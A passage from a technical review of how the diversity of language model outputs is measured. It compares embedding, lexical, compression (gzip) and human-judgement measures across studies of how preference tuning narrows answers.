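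Embedding distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity of two answers' embeddings, averaged over all pairs. It is 0 if all the embeddings point in the same direction.

Natural language inference (NLI) diversity uses a classifier that estimates whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The classifier compares sentences at the same position in two answers. The similarity of each pair is the probability of implication minus the probability of contradiction, and the diversity score is 1 minus the average similarity. A score near 0 means that the answers imply each other, a score of 1 is neutral, and a score above 1 means that contradictions outweigh implications.

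The Vendi Score measures the effective number of distinct answers, which here ranges from 1 to 16. The score is exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ), where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the 16-by-16 matrix of similarities between answers, with each entry divided by 16. Two groups of eight identical answers, with a similarity of 0 between the groups, would score 2. The similarities come from the same embeddings as the embedding distance, so agreement between the two measures is not independent confirmation.

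The next table shows how embedding distance changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's value and averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Lineage | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

Think lost most of its diversity before preference tuning began. Instruct's SFT figure reflects a partial recovery, because its SFT started from the Think model that had already lost 62%. DPO then removed much of the diversity this second round of SFT had restored. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, since imitating two models leaves less variety than imitating several. That is plausible, but Instruct also went through SFT twice, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.

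### Lexical diversity rose as embedding distance fell

Embedding distance fell on all 15 tasks in both Think and Instruct. Lexical diversity rose on ten of them, most on WritingPrompts, a collection of story prompts from Reddit.

| Task | EAD: base | Think | Instruct | Embedding distance: base | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WritingPrompts (stories) | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
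| PRISM (contested topics) | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts) | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| CNN/DailyMail (news summaries) | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| XSum (news summaries) | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

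In both lineages, the two measures fell on the same five tasks: XSum, two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of programming tasks.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the collapse is in meaning, not wording. But EAD pools all 16 answers, so, like CR, it mixes repetition within answers with repetition between them. Suppose each of a base model's 16 stories contains 1,000 n-grams, only 200 of them distinct because the story loops, and no two stories share any. Then 20% of the pooled n-grams are distinct. Now suppose each of a tuned model's stories contains 1,000 distinct n-grams, of which 200 appear in all 16 stories and the other 800 appear in no other story. The pool then has 16 × 800 + 200 = 13,000 distinct n-grams out of 16,000, or 81%. The tuned model's measured lexical diversity is about four times as high, even though only its stories share n-grams with each other.

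Some of the real increase probably has this cause. The base model's EAD was lowest on WritingPrompts, PRISM, WildBench and CRUXEval, which also have the longest answers on average across the models. Longer answers leave more room for loops, and EAD corrects only weakly for length. Sixteen stories of 700 words come to roughly 15,000 tokens, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 the adjustment lowers the denominator by 7%. Karouzos and colleagues checked whether length explains diversity, but they used embedding distance rather than EAD. Sampling settings also contributed, since the base model's EAD on WritingPrompts rose from 0.23 to 0.36 at its recommended settings.

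Loops can't explain everything, because the tuned models' score of about 0.80 is high in itself. Single tokens such as "the" recur constantly in English, so an average this high means most of the longer n-grams appeared only once across all 16 stories.

DPO also raised EAD while lowering embedding distance, on ten tasks in Think and eleven in Instruct. The models had probably already lost most of their loops in SFT. On CNN/DailyMail, Instruct's EAD rose from 0.43 to 0.53 as its embedding distance fell from 0.223 to 0.075. Some of that fall in distance was probably due to fewer bad summaries, since a model judge preferred 95% of the summaries to the reference after DPO, up from 20% before.

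Preference tuning may encourage models to vary their wording while repeating similar meanings, because an annotator comparing two answers can notice that one repeats itself, but not that the model tells a similar story every time.

### Are the tuned stories really alike?

Karouzos and colleagues describe the tuned answers as varied wording for "semantically identical content", which is too strong a claim for the stories. An embedding distance of 0.20 means an average similarity of 0.80, and Schaeffer and colleagues found, using other embeddings, that many pairs of answers with different ideas are more similar than that. Part of the fall in distance may also come from tuned models keeping to the prompt while a base model's stories drift from it. A model judge preferred the tuned stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons.

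The Vendi Score for the stories fell from 6.9 to 2.6, but the score mostly reflects the average distance between stories. Karouzos and colleagues interpret it as the number of effective modes, yet 16 stories that all lie 0.20 apart would score about 2.7 without forming any groups. A score of 2.6 therefore does not show that the model has two or three plots.

On the stories, NLI diversity fell only slightly in Think, from 1.16 to 1.12, and fell to 1.02 in Instruct. This is weak evidence that the plots still differed, because two stories with the same plot contradict each other if the hero is a sailor in one and a nurse in the other.

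Counts of distinct answers give some evidence that the narrowing is real. In the NoveltyBench results in the previous section, which used different prompts, the Instruct version of Olmo 3 gave about a third fewer distinct answers than the base model. Here, its embedding distance was about two thirds lower than the base model's. The tuned models' answers seem to converge in meaning, but embeddings probably exaggerate how much.

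Opinions can also converge without shared phrases. Dierking and colleagues trained their models only on multiple-choice questions, but when the models later wrote free-form answers, they increasingly took the side favoured in training. A language model rated which side the answers took on a seven-point scale. The training included no written arguments from which the models could have copied phrases along with the opinion, so the change might well not show up in a compression-based measure.

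### Would gzip miss the convergence?

Karouzos and colleagues used no compressor, so their results are only indirect evidence about gzip. Shaib and colleagues found that CR correlated with scores based on word sequences, which is the main reason to expect gzip to behave like EAD. If that correlation holds here, the tuned stories would have a lower CR than the base model's and look more diverse, even though their embeddings are closer together.

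This is probably right for the comparison with the base model, because looping text compresses so well. Gzip's window would strengthen the effect. Sixteen stories of 700 words take up about 67 KB, so gzip could compare each story only with the seven or eight before it, but it would find every loop within a story.

The inference is much weaker for comparisons between later stages, because the changes in EAD are smaller and part of that correlation comes from length. Hadad and colleagues also found with GPT texts that a varied vocabulary doesn't guarantee a low CR. The Olmo 3 models and the code for the study are public, so anyone could generate the answers again and run gzip on them.

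### Older and newer evidence on wording

Wording and meaning have sometimes become less varied together. In 2023, Kirk and colleagues used EAD, embedding distance and NLI diversity to compare SFT and RLHF versions of LLaMA 7B on summarizing Reddit posts and following general instructions. The summaries became less varied in both wording and embeddings after RLHF, so a compression measure would probably have indicated the direction of the change correctly.

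On the same kind of summaries, DPO raised Instruct's EAD from 0.69 to 0.71 but lowered its embedding distance from 0.27 to 0.20. The two studies used different models, training methods and temperatures, any of which could explain why only one found a loss of lexical diversity.

In *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024) gave base and instruction-tuned models from six families the same story prompts and collected one story per prompt. The tuned models used a wider range of words but varied less in sentence structure and, to a smaller extent, in meaning. In OLMo, the one model whose training stages were scored separately, SFT had little effect, while DPO increased the range of words and reduced the variety of sentence structures.

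Guo and colleagues calculated lexical diversity from a fixed number of randomly chosen n-grams (40,000), so length is a less likely explanation than in the Olmo 3 study. Loops in the base models' stories could still have lowered those models' scores. Because each prompt had only one story, the results describe variety across prompts, not among answers to the same prompt.

Guo and colleagues found a correlation of −0.14 between lexical and semantic diversity, so one barely predicted the other. Raising the temperature made the vocabulary more varied but had no consistent effect on the diversity of meaning. Diversity of sentence structure had a correlation of 0.55 with semantic diversity. This is a modest reason to report CR-POS alongside CR, although the study compared grammatical trees, not strings of part-of-speech tags.

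Model texts can even exceed human texts in lexical variety. Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, compared 240 essays by people with 120 by four versions of ChatGPT, all on whether broad knowledge is better than specialising in one subject. In a stretch of 50 words, people used between 38 and 39 different words on average, GPT-3.5 used 41 and o4-mini used 45. The ChatGPT essays scored higher on all six measures of lexical diversity, although one of these is just text length.

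Kendro and colleagues found that the newer versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4.5 and o4-mini, repeated words less than the older ones and were further from the human essays. Each version wrote 30 essays on the same question. But the researchers measured variety within each essay, so all 30 could have made the same argument without lowering any of the scores.

### When a shared template hides different content

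A compression measure can also make the opposite error and treat similar text as similar in meaning. Programs are a good test because a computer can check what they do. The expressions "return a + b" and "return a * b" differ by one character, so gzip can copy nearly all of one from the other, yet they give different results for most inputs. A loop and a recursive function, by contrast, may look different but always return the same result.

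In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) measured meaning without embeddings by comparing what programs do when run. They wrote 108 open-ended programming tasks that specified the form of the input but let the model decide what the program should compute. They ran the programs on a fixed set of test inputs and treated two working programs as equivalent if all their outputs matched. Preference-tuned models had lower lexical and syntactic diversity than the other models but no loss of semantic diversity. In creative writing, by contrast, preference tuning was associated with more varied wording.

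If gzip follows the lexical scores, CR would therefore indicate a loss of diversity in the programming tasks that does not appear in the programs' behaviour. However, the semantic score also rises when more programs work. The tuned models' working programs were less varied, but more of their programs worked, which offset the difference. The pairwise version of the score also counts a working program and a broken one as different. Eight identical working programs and eight broken ones would score 64/120, or 0.53, although they include only one distinct working program.

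The Olmo 3 results include milder cases in ordinary text. In Think, the final stage of reinforcement learning lowered EAD on 12 of the 15 tasks but raised embedding distance on 13. On CNN/DailyMail, EAD fell from 0.62 to 0.59 while embedding distance rose from 0.059 to 0.091. The changes are small and come from a single training run, but diversity fell by the lexical measure and rose slightly by the embedding measure.

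A larger change appeared when Karouzos and colleagues stopped the final Think model from writing out its reasoning before answering. On the Reddit summaries, EAD fell from 0.78 to 0.56, while embedding distance doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. This contradicts their statement that suppressing the reasoning never restores diversity. The summaries also got worse, beating the reference in 12.5% of comparisons instead of 38%, so some of the added distance may come from summaries that misrepresent the post.

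## Do compression scores match human judgements of difference?

Embedding distance and lexical measures often give conflicting results about whether a model's answers have become more alike. Human judgements can show which is closer to what readers notice. In the most direct test of gzip, its scores matched people's judgements only weakly overall, but much better for some kinds of question than others.

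### Five answers, or one answer five times

A clean way to test a diversity measure is to score sets of answers that people wrote to be varied or repetitive. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) gave crowdworkers the start of a story, a Reddit comment or the first three words of a sentence. The workers wrote five responses that differed as much as possible in content and structure, then picked one and rephrased it five times, keeping its content. Each of the three tasks had 100 sets with varied content and 100 with repeated content.

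For the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?", one varied set of answers includes "Pretty much everything", "Nothing, really" and "Why do you even care?" A repetitive set includes "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and "Very little, it was uneventful". The repetitive sets are the hard case because they express one idea in many wordings.

A measure's result on this test is the Spearman correlation between its scores and the known labels, which is 1 when both rank the sets in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. Because there are only two labels, a measure that gives every set a different score cannot reach 1. Its maximum is about √(3p(1 − p)), where p is the share of sets with one of the labels. For an even split, the maximum is about 0.87.

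| Measure | Story endings | Replies to comments | Sentence completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Sentence-BERT embeddings | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Ratings by ten other people | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

Distinct n-grams did better than chance because it is hard to change what a sentence says without changing its words. Tevet and Berant collected 6,000 sets, a benchmark they call McDiv, and selected 3,000 of them to remove this clue. They sorted the sets by distinct n-gram score, divided them into groups of 40, and drew equal numbers of varied and repetitive sets from each group. On this subset, distinct n-grams had a correlation of practically zero, as intended. Sentence-BERT still reached 0.53 to 0.73, and people reached 0.70 to 0.84 on samples of 200 sets.

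Tevet and Berant did not test a compressor. Gzip would probably perform much like distinct n-grams, moderately well on the full benchmark and poorly on the subset, because the compression ratio (CR) correlates with scores of that kind. Gzip also works by replacing repeated strings, and five short sentences contain few of them. A score based on a language model, such as the one in *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026), might do better.

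In another test, Tevet and Berant had models write sets of ten responses at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2. Distinct n-grams correlated with temperature at 0.76 to 0.91, while human ratings correlated at only 0.69 to 0.81. Tevet and Berant conclude that temperature mostly changes the form of responses. If so, a diversity measure could rise with temperature without detecting variety of content.

In Tevet and Berant's pilot experiments, people struggled to judge the diversity of sets of more than ten responses, so ratings like these cannot directly validate a score for 16 or 50 answers. The pilot raters also gave low diversity ratings to varied sets of poor responses. In the main study, Tevet and Berant therefore had raters score the quality of one response first and told them to ignore quality when rating diversity.

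*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) reports a similar problem. Three evaluators rated sets of five stories on a five-point scale. Stories from one training method averaged only 1.8 for quality, and they ranked relatively lower on human ratings of diversity than on the automatic measure. Their poor quality may explain the gap. Gzip has the opposite bias, scoring garbled text as more diverse because it is hard to compress.

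### Gzip against 22 annotators

Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) compared gzip directly with human judgements in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*. They studied functional diversity, or whether a user would see two responses as meaningfully different for the task. Two riddles are functionally different if their creative elements differ, whereas answers to a factual question must name different facts.

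GPT-4o wrote 105 pairs of responses, three for each of five prompts in each of seven categories. For each prompt, one pair came from ordinary sampling at temperature 1.0, one from asking for several different responses at once, and one from asking for another response after the first. To save annotators time, the researchers used only responses shorter than the median for their category. They dropped an eighth category, mathematics, because several annotators could not follow the solutions.

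Eleven annotators labelled each pair of responses "same" or "different" according to whether a user would find them meaningfully different. Another eleven did the same but also saw a definition of the difference that mattered for that kind of task. The two groups' majority votes correlated at 0.90, so people mostly applied the same standards with or without the definitions.

Jain and colleagues joined the two responses, compressed them with gzip and divided the compressed size by the original size. This is the inverse of CR, so a higher score means less redundancy. Using CR instead would reverse the sign of each correlation but not change its size. The score is not a normalised compression distance (NCD), so repetition inside one response affects it.

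The next table gives correlations with the majority vote of the annotators who saw no definitions. Vocabulary difference is the share of a pair's distinct words that appear in only one of the two responses. The model judges were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet, and their instructions included the definition for each task.

| Kind of prompt | Gzip | Vocabulary difference | Embedding distance | Model judges |
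|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 105 pairs | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.90 to 0.94 |
| One correct answer | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Several correct answers | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Random choice | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Practical problem | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.83 to 1.00 |
| Encyclopedia question | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.76 to 0.87 |
| Creative writing | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.67 to 0.87 |
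| Advice or opinion | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

The model judges' lead over embeddings is probably smaller than it looks. The judges answer yes or no, so they can reach 1.00, while a measure with finer gradations cannot exceed about 0.87. Also, for two of every three pairs, Jain and colleagues had prompted GPT-4o with the same definitions of difference that the judges received, which probably produced many clear-cut cases. Gzip has the same maximum as embeddings and vocabulary difference, but its overall result is far below both.

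The NoveltyBench counts of distinct answers described earlier are only approximate, because the classifier behind them had a correlation of 0.60 with the annotators in this study. Jain and colleagues also used GPT-4o as a guided judge after further DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Functional diversity did not collapse and sometimes increased. Like the DivPO experiments, which started from the same model, this result shows only the effect of further tuning.

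### Why is gzip's overall figure so low?

Gzip's overall correlation of 0.28 is lower than its correlation in five of the seven categories, probably because the overall figure ranks very short and very long answers together. When the prompt asks for a coin toss, the answers "Heads" and "Tails" total 10 bytes. Gzip turns them into a 30-byte file, mostly because of its fixed overhead, so the pair scores 3.0. Two answers of "Heads" still score more than 2.5. A pair of long answers usually scores about 0.5, however much they differ, so the overall ranking places two identical coin tosses above two essays with opposite conclusions.

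This explanation is an inference, since Jain and colleagues did not test the effect of length, but their wider results support it. Across the different ways of sampling GPT-4o, average gzip scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.51 for practical problems and from 0.90 to 2.34 for random choices. Comparing pairs only within the same prompt, or using an NCD with the overhead subtracted, would remove much of the problem.

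Pooling across categories can't explain the low correlations within single-answer questions and creative writing. The 0.06 correlation for single-answer questions seems to depend on one pair. Jain and colleagues do not report how many pairs the annotators labelled "different", but if it was only one of the 15, the highest possible correlation would be 0.43, which is what embeddings achieved. Gzip's 0.06 would then mean that it ranked this pair seventh most different.

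Their results for 53 single-answer questions are stronger evidence that gzip fails on this task. With ordinary sampling at temperature 1.0, GPT-4o gave an average of 2.11 different answers in five attempts. When the researchers asked it for new responses with the same answer, the average fell to 1.06. The gzip score nevertheless rose from 0.57 to 0.70, which indicates more diversity and is equivalent to a fall in CR from about 1.75 to 1.43. Changes in length may explain part of the rise, but rewording alone could raise the score. For example, one response identifies the fish named after Gloria Hollister as *Polymixia hollisterae*, and another says that *Polymixia hollisterae* "commemorates the contributions of Gloria Hollister to science".

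The creative-writing result is less certain. Annotators disagreed most on this task, where two people gave the same label only 74% of the time. When Jain and colleagues used the majority vote of the annotators who saw definitions, gzip's correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.39. The prompts in this category also range from riddles to stories, so length may interfere here too.

Fifteen pairs are too few to rank the tasks reliably. Even if all the pairs were independent, a rough 95% range would run from −0.35 to 0.65 for creative writing and from 0.3 to 0.9 for encyclopedia questions. The encyclopedia result stayed between 0.71 and 0.75 whichever group's labels the researchers used and whether they took a majority vote or an average. Answers that give different facts usually also contain different names. For example, one response to a request for three influential people of the nineteenth century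 lists Darwin, Queen Victoria and Marx, and another lists Lincoln, Nightingale and Tolstoy.

None of this evidence tests the compression ratio of a large pool of texts, which Nair and Wang measured with gzip for arguments about values. Averaging people's judgements of pairs may also give a different result from asking them to judge a whole set. For replies to comments, Tevet and Berant found that ratings of whole sets correlated more strongly with sampling temperature (0.81) than averaged ratings of pairs did (0.74).

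### Readers notice form as well as meaning

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had eight annotators rate the similarity of 90 pairs of answers to open-ended prompts on a five-point scale, with three ratings per pair. The annotators first rated overall similarity. A day later, they rated similarity in meaning and in form separately, with form including layout, sentence construction and tone.

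Meaning mattered more, but form had its own effect. Among pairs with equal form ratings, meaning had a correlation of 0.714 with overall similarity. Among pairs with equal meaning ratings, form had a correlation of 0.326. (These are partial correlations, which adjust for the other rating statistically.)

Qiu and colleagues took three pairs of answers with little meaning in common and gave them all headings, bullet points, emphasis, and formulaic openings and closings. Raters scored these pairs lower than ordinary low-similarity pairs for similarity of meaning, but the same or higher for overall similarity. A shared template can apparently make answers seem more alike than their content warrants, though three pairs are little evidence.

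Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.417 with the meaning ratings and only 0.140 with the form ratings, the latter not statistically significant. Three other measures correlated more strongly with the meaning ratings: an embedding-based measure that matches each sentence with the most similar sentence in the other answer (0.606), and BLEU (0.538) and ROUGE-L (0.525), which measure shared wording.

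The BLEU and ROUGE-L results are mildly encouraging for the use of compressors, because they suggest that shared wording is some evidence of shared meaning between answers to the same prompt. But the comparison may understate how well embeddings perform. Qiu and colleagues chose the pairs by embedding similarity and left out the most and least similar 5%, and narrowing a measure's range tends to lower its correlations. This difference in range may also help explain why embeddings did so much better in the study by Jain and colleagues, where many pairs were near-copies or deliberately different.

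Annotators agreed much more about form than about meaning. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.606 for form and 0.329 for meaning. No automatic measure can match human ratings of meaning very closely if people disagree this much.

### Opposite trends within and between models

Qiu and colleagues applied 25 measures of similarity to 15 open-weight models, one from each of five families for each year from 2024 to 2026. Among the measures that changed significantly, answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of 22, and answers from different models became less alike on 14 of 21. Embedding distance alone would have suggested that different models were becoming more alike, since it fell by 10.0% between models, while the sentence-matching distance rose by 9.6%.

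The researchers found that 18 current models gave answers with similar meanings but different wording. They used a scale where 0 means answers from different models are as far apart as random pairs of answers, and 1 means they are as close as answers from a single model. The models scored 0.905 when compared by embedding similarity and 0.341 when compared by BLEU.

A compression score could therefore rise or fall depending on which texts go into the file. If gzip agrees with most of these measures, newer models' answers will look more redundant when each model is scored alone, but a pool of answers from several models may not. Researchers should report the single-model and pooled scores separately.

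Qiu and colleagues compared Olmo 3 with another open model, Tülu 3, after each training stage and found that preference tuning brought the two closer in both meaning and wording. The embedding distance between them fell from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO, and their wording overlapped more as measured by BLEU and ROUGE-L. This is compatible with the earlier finding that DPO usually raised lexical diversity in Olmo 3, because that finding concerned several answers from one model.

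### Can a compressor measure form?

None of the 25 measures is a compressor, so the study only indirectly supports using compression to measure form. Human ratings of form correlated most strongly with whether both answers used lists (0.590), how densely they used them (0.548) and how similar they were in length (0.412). Gzip is poorly suited to detecting these features.

A bullet marker made of a line break, a hyphen and a space takes up three bytes. With gzip's standard codes, replacing it with a pointer to another marker 50 bytes back saves one byte. If both answers are lists, gzip can replace most markers in the second answer with pointers to earlier ones in the same answer. Compressing the two answers together therefore saves almost nothing extra from their shared layout, so the layout would hardly affect NCD.

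Gzip compresses repeated stock phrases well. If "Let me know if you have any questions" appears in an earlier answer, gzip can replace its 37 bytes with a pointer of about three bytes. But formulaic openings and closings correlated only weakly with people's ratings of form.

Compressors are therefore useful, but only for measuring shared phrasing. They complement embeddings, which largely miss form, but counts of lists, headings and words would better capture the similarities of form that readers notice most. Qiu and colleagues have released their data, as have Tevet and Berant, so researchers could check this by running gzip and NCD on texts that people have already rated.

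## When is lower diversity not a loss?

A model that stops making mistakes will usually give more similar answers, because wrong answers tend to differ from right ones and from each other. Its diversity score then falls, although users have lost nothing they wanted. A score based on compression or embeddings doesn't measure correctness, so it can't show whether the missing answers were errors, gibberish or good ideas.

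### Ten answers to one sum

Suppose a model answers "What is 15% of 80?" ten times. The correct answer is 12, and two natural ways to reach it are multiplying 80 by 0.15 and adding 10% of 80 (8) to 5% of 80 (4). In the table, each method and each wrong answer counts as a separate kind of answer. The effective number of kinds is one divided by the sum of their squared shares.

| Ten answers | Multiply | Add | Errors | Effective number, all answers | Effective number, correct answers |
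|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 3 | 3 | 4, all different | 4.5 | 2 |
| After tuning, both methods kept | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| After tuning, one method lost | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If tuning removes only the errors, the effective number for all answers falls by more than half, but the model still uses both methods as evenly as before. Readers can use the last column to tell this case from a real loss.

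A compressor does not check whether answers are correct, and it may treat an error as a near-copy of a correct answer, as with the two programs that differed by one character. Researchers could discard the wrong answers before compressing, but would then need to compare equal numbers of correct answers, because the compression ratio rises with the number of texts. The average pairwise normalized compression distance (NCD) largely avoids this problem.

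### The split by correctness

Karouzos and colleagues made this kind of split with embedding distance, using the Olmo 3 models described earlier. On six tasks with checkable answers, they measured the average distance among all 16 answers to a prompt and among only the correct ones. They treat a fall in the distance among correct answers as genuine narrowing and express it as a share of the fall among all answers.

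They report that 83.4% of the drop in diversity remained among correct outputs on IFEval, which tests instructions with checkable requirements. The share was 57% to 64% in mathematics. On the programming tasks, it was 38% for MBPP and less than 10% for HumanEval. The next table gives their averages for the base model and the final Instruct model, and the share calculated from those averages.

| Task | All answers: base | Instruct | Correct answers: base | Instruct | Share of drop remaining |
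|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 | 0.154 | 0.333 | 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.146 | 0.057 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.078 | 0.135 | 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP | 0.291 | 0.069 | 0.196 | 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH-Geometry | 0.198 | 0.101 | 0.145 | 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 | 0.093 | 0.123 | 0.091 | 10% |

Most of the calculated shares are somewhat higher than those stated in the paper, but only for MBPP does the difference change the conclusion. The stated 38% matches the share of the drop that disappears when wrong programs are left out, so the paper has probably swapped it with the share that remains. Based on these averages, most of the narrowing on MBPP happened among correct programs. The share is similar for the final Think model, at 65%.

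The HumanEval result means little. The base model solved only 23 of the 164 problems (14%) at least once in 16 attempts, and measuring distance requires at least two correct answers to the same problem. Its figure for correct programs therefore comes from at most 23 problems, presumably easy ones with short, similar solutions. The other tasks are less affected, but their base and tuned averages also cover different sets of prompts. Comparing the models only on prompts where both have at least two correct answers would fix this.

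On IFEval, an answer is "correct" if it meets the checkable requirements, such as a rule about format. A rambling answer that follows the rule still counts as correct, so some of the 91% may be bad text that passed the filter.

A narrower range of correct programs may matter little to someone who asks once, but it can matter to someone who samples repeatedly. On MBPP, the tuned Instruct model solved more problems than the base model in one attempt (37.8% vs. 23.9%), but it gained less from extra attempts and solved slightly fewer within 16 (53.2% vs. 54.0%).

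Even varied errors can be useful. In majority voting, a program samples several answers and keeps the most common one, so it helps when the wrong answers disagree. If four of ten answers are correct, they win when the six wrong answers all differ but lose when the six are identical. Karouzos and colleagues compared two models that each got about 49% of algebra problems right on a single attempt. Voting raised accuracy by 15 points for the model with more varied correct solutions and by 7 points for the other. They credit this variety, but it can't help the vote directly, since all correct solutions to a problem end in the same answer.

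### Several views in one answer

Open-ended questions have no answer key, so it is harder to tell what tuning has removed. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argued in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that most of the apparent loss of diversity on such questions was harmless. In their view, a tuned model leaves out useless material and combines into one answer the information that the base model spreads over several.

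One study compared the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 with its preference-tuned Chat version on 434 yes-or-no questions about controversial topics and 50 open-ended questions, with five answers per question. It measured the similarity of two answers as the number of distinct word stems they shared divided by the number that appeared in either. Average similarity rose from 0.17 to 0.36 on the controversial questions and from 0.11 to 0.34 on the open-ended ones. The Chat answers were also about eleven times as long on the controversial questions and nearly four times as long on the open-ended ones.

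GPT-4 then classified each answer to the controversial questions as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The base model mostly answered yes or no, while Chat mostly presented both sides, and its five answers took the same stance more consistently. Lake and colleagues describe this as a shift from distributional pluralism, where different samples express different views, to Overton pluralism, where a single answer covers a range of views. A compressor would probably detect only the increase in shared wording.

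In a test for lost content, GPT-4 rated how fully a Chat answer covered the information in each base answer, and how helpful the base answer was. Base answers with a lot of information missing from the Chat answer were usually unhelpful.

This is good evidence that much of the base model's variety was worthless, but weaker evidence that nothing valuable disappeared. The base model's answers to the controversial questions averaged only 2.21 out of 5 for helpfulness. A short answer that made one unusual point well might have received a low rating, so losing it would look harmless. An answer that covers both sides may also give each argument less force than one that argues a single side. Lake and colleagues acknowledge that two English datasets, models of at most 7 billion parameters and GPT-4's judgements limit their conclusions.

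Gathering several views into one answer helps a person who asks only once. But if a hundred people ask and all get the same four arguments, none of them sees a fifth argument that the base model would occasionally have made.

### Counting only usable answers

Shypula and colleagues include quality in their measure of diversity. In its simplest form, their effective semantic diversity is the number of different valid outputs divided by the number of attempts. Two programs count as different if they produce different results on at least one test input.

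Suppose a base model makes 32 attempts and produces eight working programs, all different. Its score is 8/32, or 0.25. If a tuned model produces 28 working programs of 14 kinds in the same number of attempts, its score is 14/32, or 0.44, even though half of its working programs are repeats. The tuned model is the better choice for someone who wants many different working programs from a fixed number of attempts.

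Their results on 108 programming tasks follow this pattern. They compared versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 from different post-training stages, with 32 programs per task and three styles of prompt. Preference-tuned models scored 0.77 standard deviations higher than SFT models on effective semantic diversity. Among valid programs alone, they scored 1.31 standard deviations lower, but more of their programs worked.

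But the quality threshold is low. A program counts as valid if it runs without an error and returns something for every test input, so a function that returns the length of its input would pass. The result also depends on the number of attempts. With several hundred attempts instead of 32, a tuned model might run out of new programs while a less reliable model kept finding them.

For stories, the researchers replaced the threshold with a product. GPT-4.1 mini rated the quality of each story and the similarity of each pair, both converted to a scale from 0 to 1, and the score for a pair was

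quality of the first × quality of the second × (1 − similarity).

On a score that combines quality and dissimilarity, two mediocre but very different stories, each with a quality of 0.5 and with a similarity of 0.2, score 0.20, while two good but similar stories, each with a quality of 0.9 and with a similarity of 0.7, score 0.24. The score multiplies the two stories' qualities, so higher quality can easily outweigh a large loss of variety. On 100 story prompts, preference-tuned models scored 1.54 standard deviations above SFT models with quality included and 2.39 below them without it. The combined score is useful for choosing a model, but a higher score does not show that the stories became more varied. Reporting quality and similarity separately would be better.

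### Too much variety

More variety can be undesirable even when every answer is acceptable. Human judgements suggest that the right amount depends on the task, and some tasks have a definite target. If 70% of people in a survey choose A, 20% choose B and 10% choose C, a model that simulates these respondents should give answers in the same proportions.

Skobelev and colleagues compare a model with such a target by dividing the probability that two of the model's answers match by the probability that two people's answers match. The model is too uniform if this ratio is above 1 and too varied, or over-dispersed, if it is below 1. In the invented survey, two people give the same answer with probability 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54.

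| Hypothetical model | A | B | C | Chance that two answers agree | Ratio to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too uniform | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.815 | 1.51 |
| Too varied | 34% | 33% | 33% | 0.333 | 0.62 |
| Right variety, wrong answers | 10% | 20% | 70% | 0.54 | 1.00 |

Maximising diversity would favour the second model, which greatly exaggerates support for C. The third model has exactly the right amount of variety but reverses the population's opinion, so the ratio should accompany a direct comparison of the answers.

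In September 2026, Skobelev and colleagues reported results for four small instruction-tuned models on three large surveys of social and political attitudes. Three of the models started out too uniform on every survey, with median ratios from 1.61 to 2.92. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was already close to 1. Further SFT on human answers brought all four within 10% of the target after roughly 3,000 examples and also moved their answer proportions closer to the human ones. Training on fewer examples could move a model away from the target. On one survey, Qwen3.5-2B went from 0.99 to 2.22 before recovering.

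Over-dispersion appeared in programming, where the target was a set of accepted human solutions to contest problems. The researchers measured similarity by the number of edits needed to turn one program's syntax tree into another's. The next table gives median ratios for the same problems before and after SFT on human solutions.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.035 | 0.971 |
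| Gemma 3 4B | 1.637 | 0.974 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.740 | 0.915 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.844 | 1.003 |

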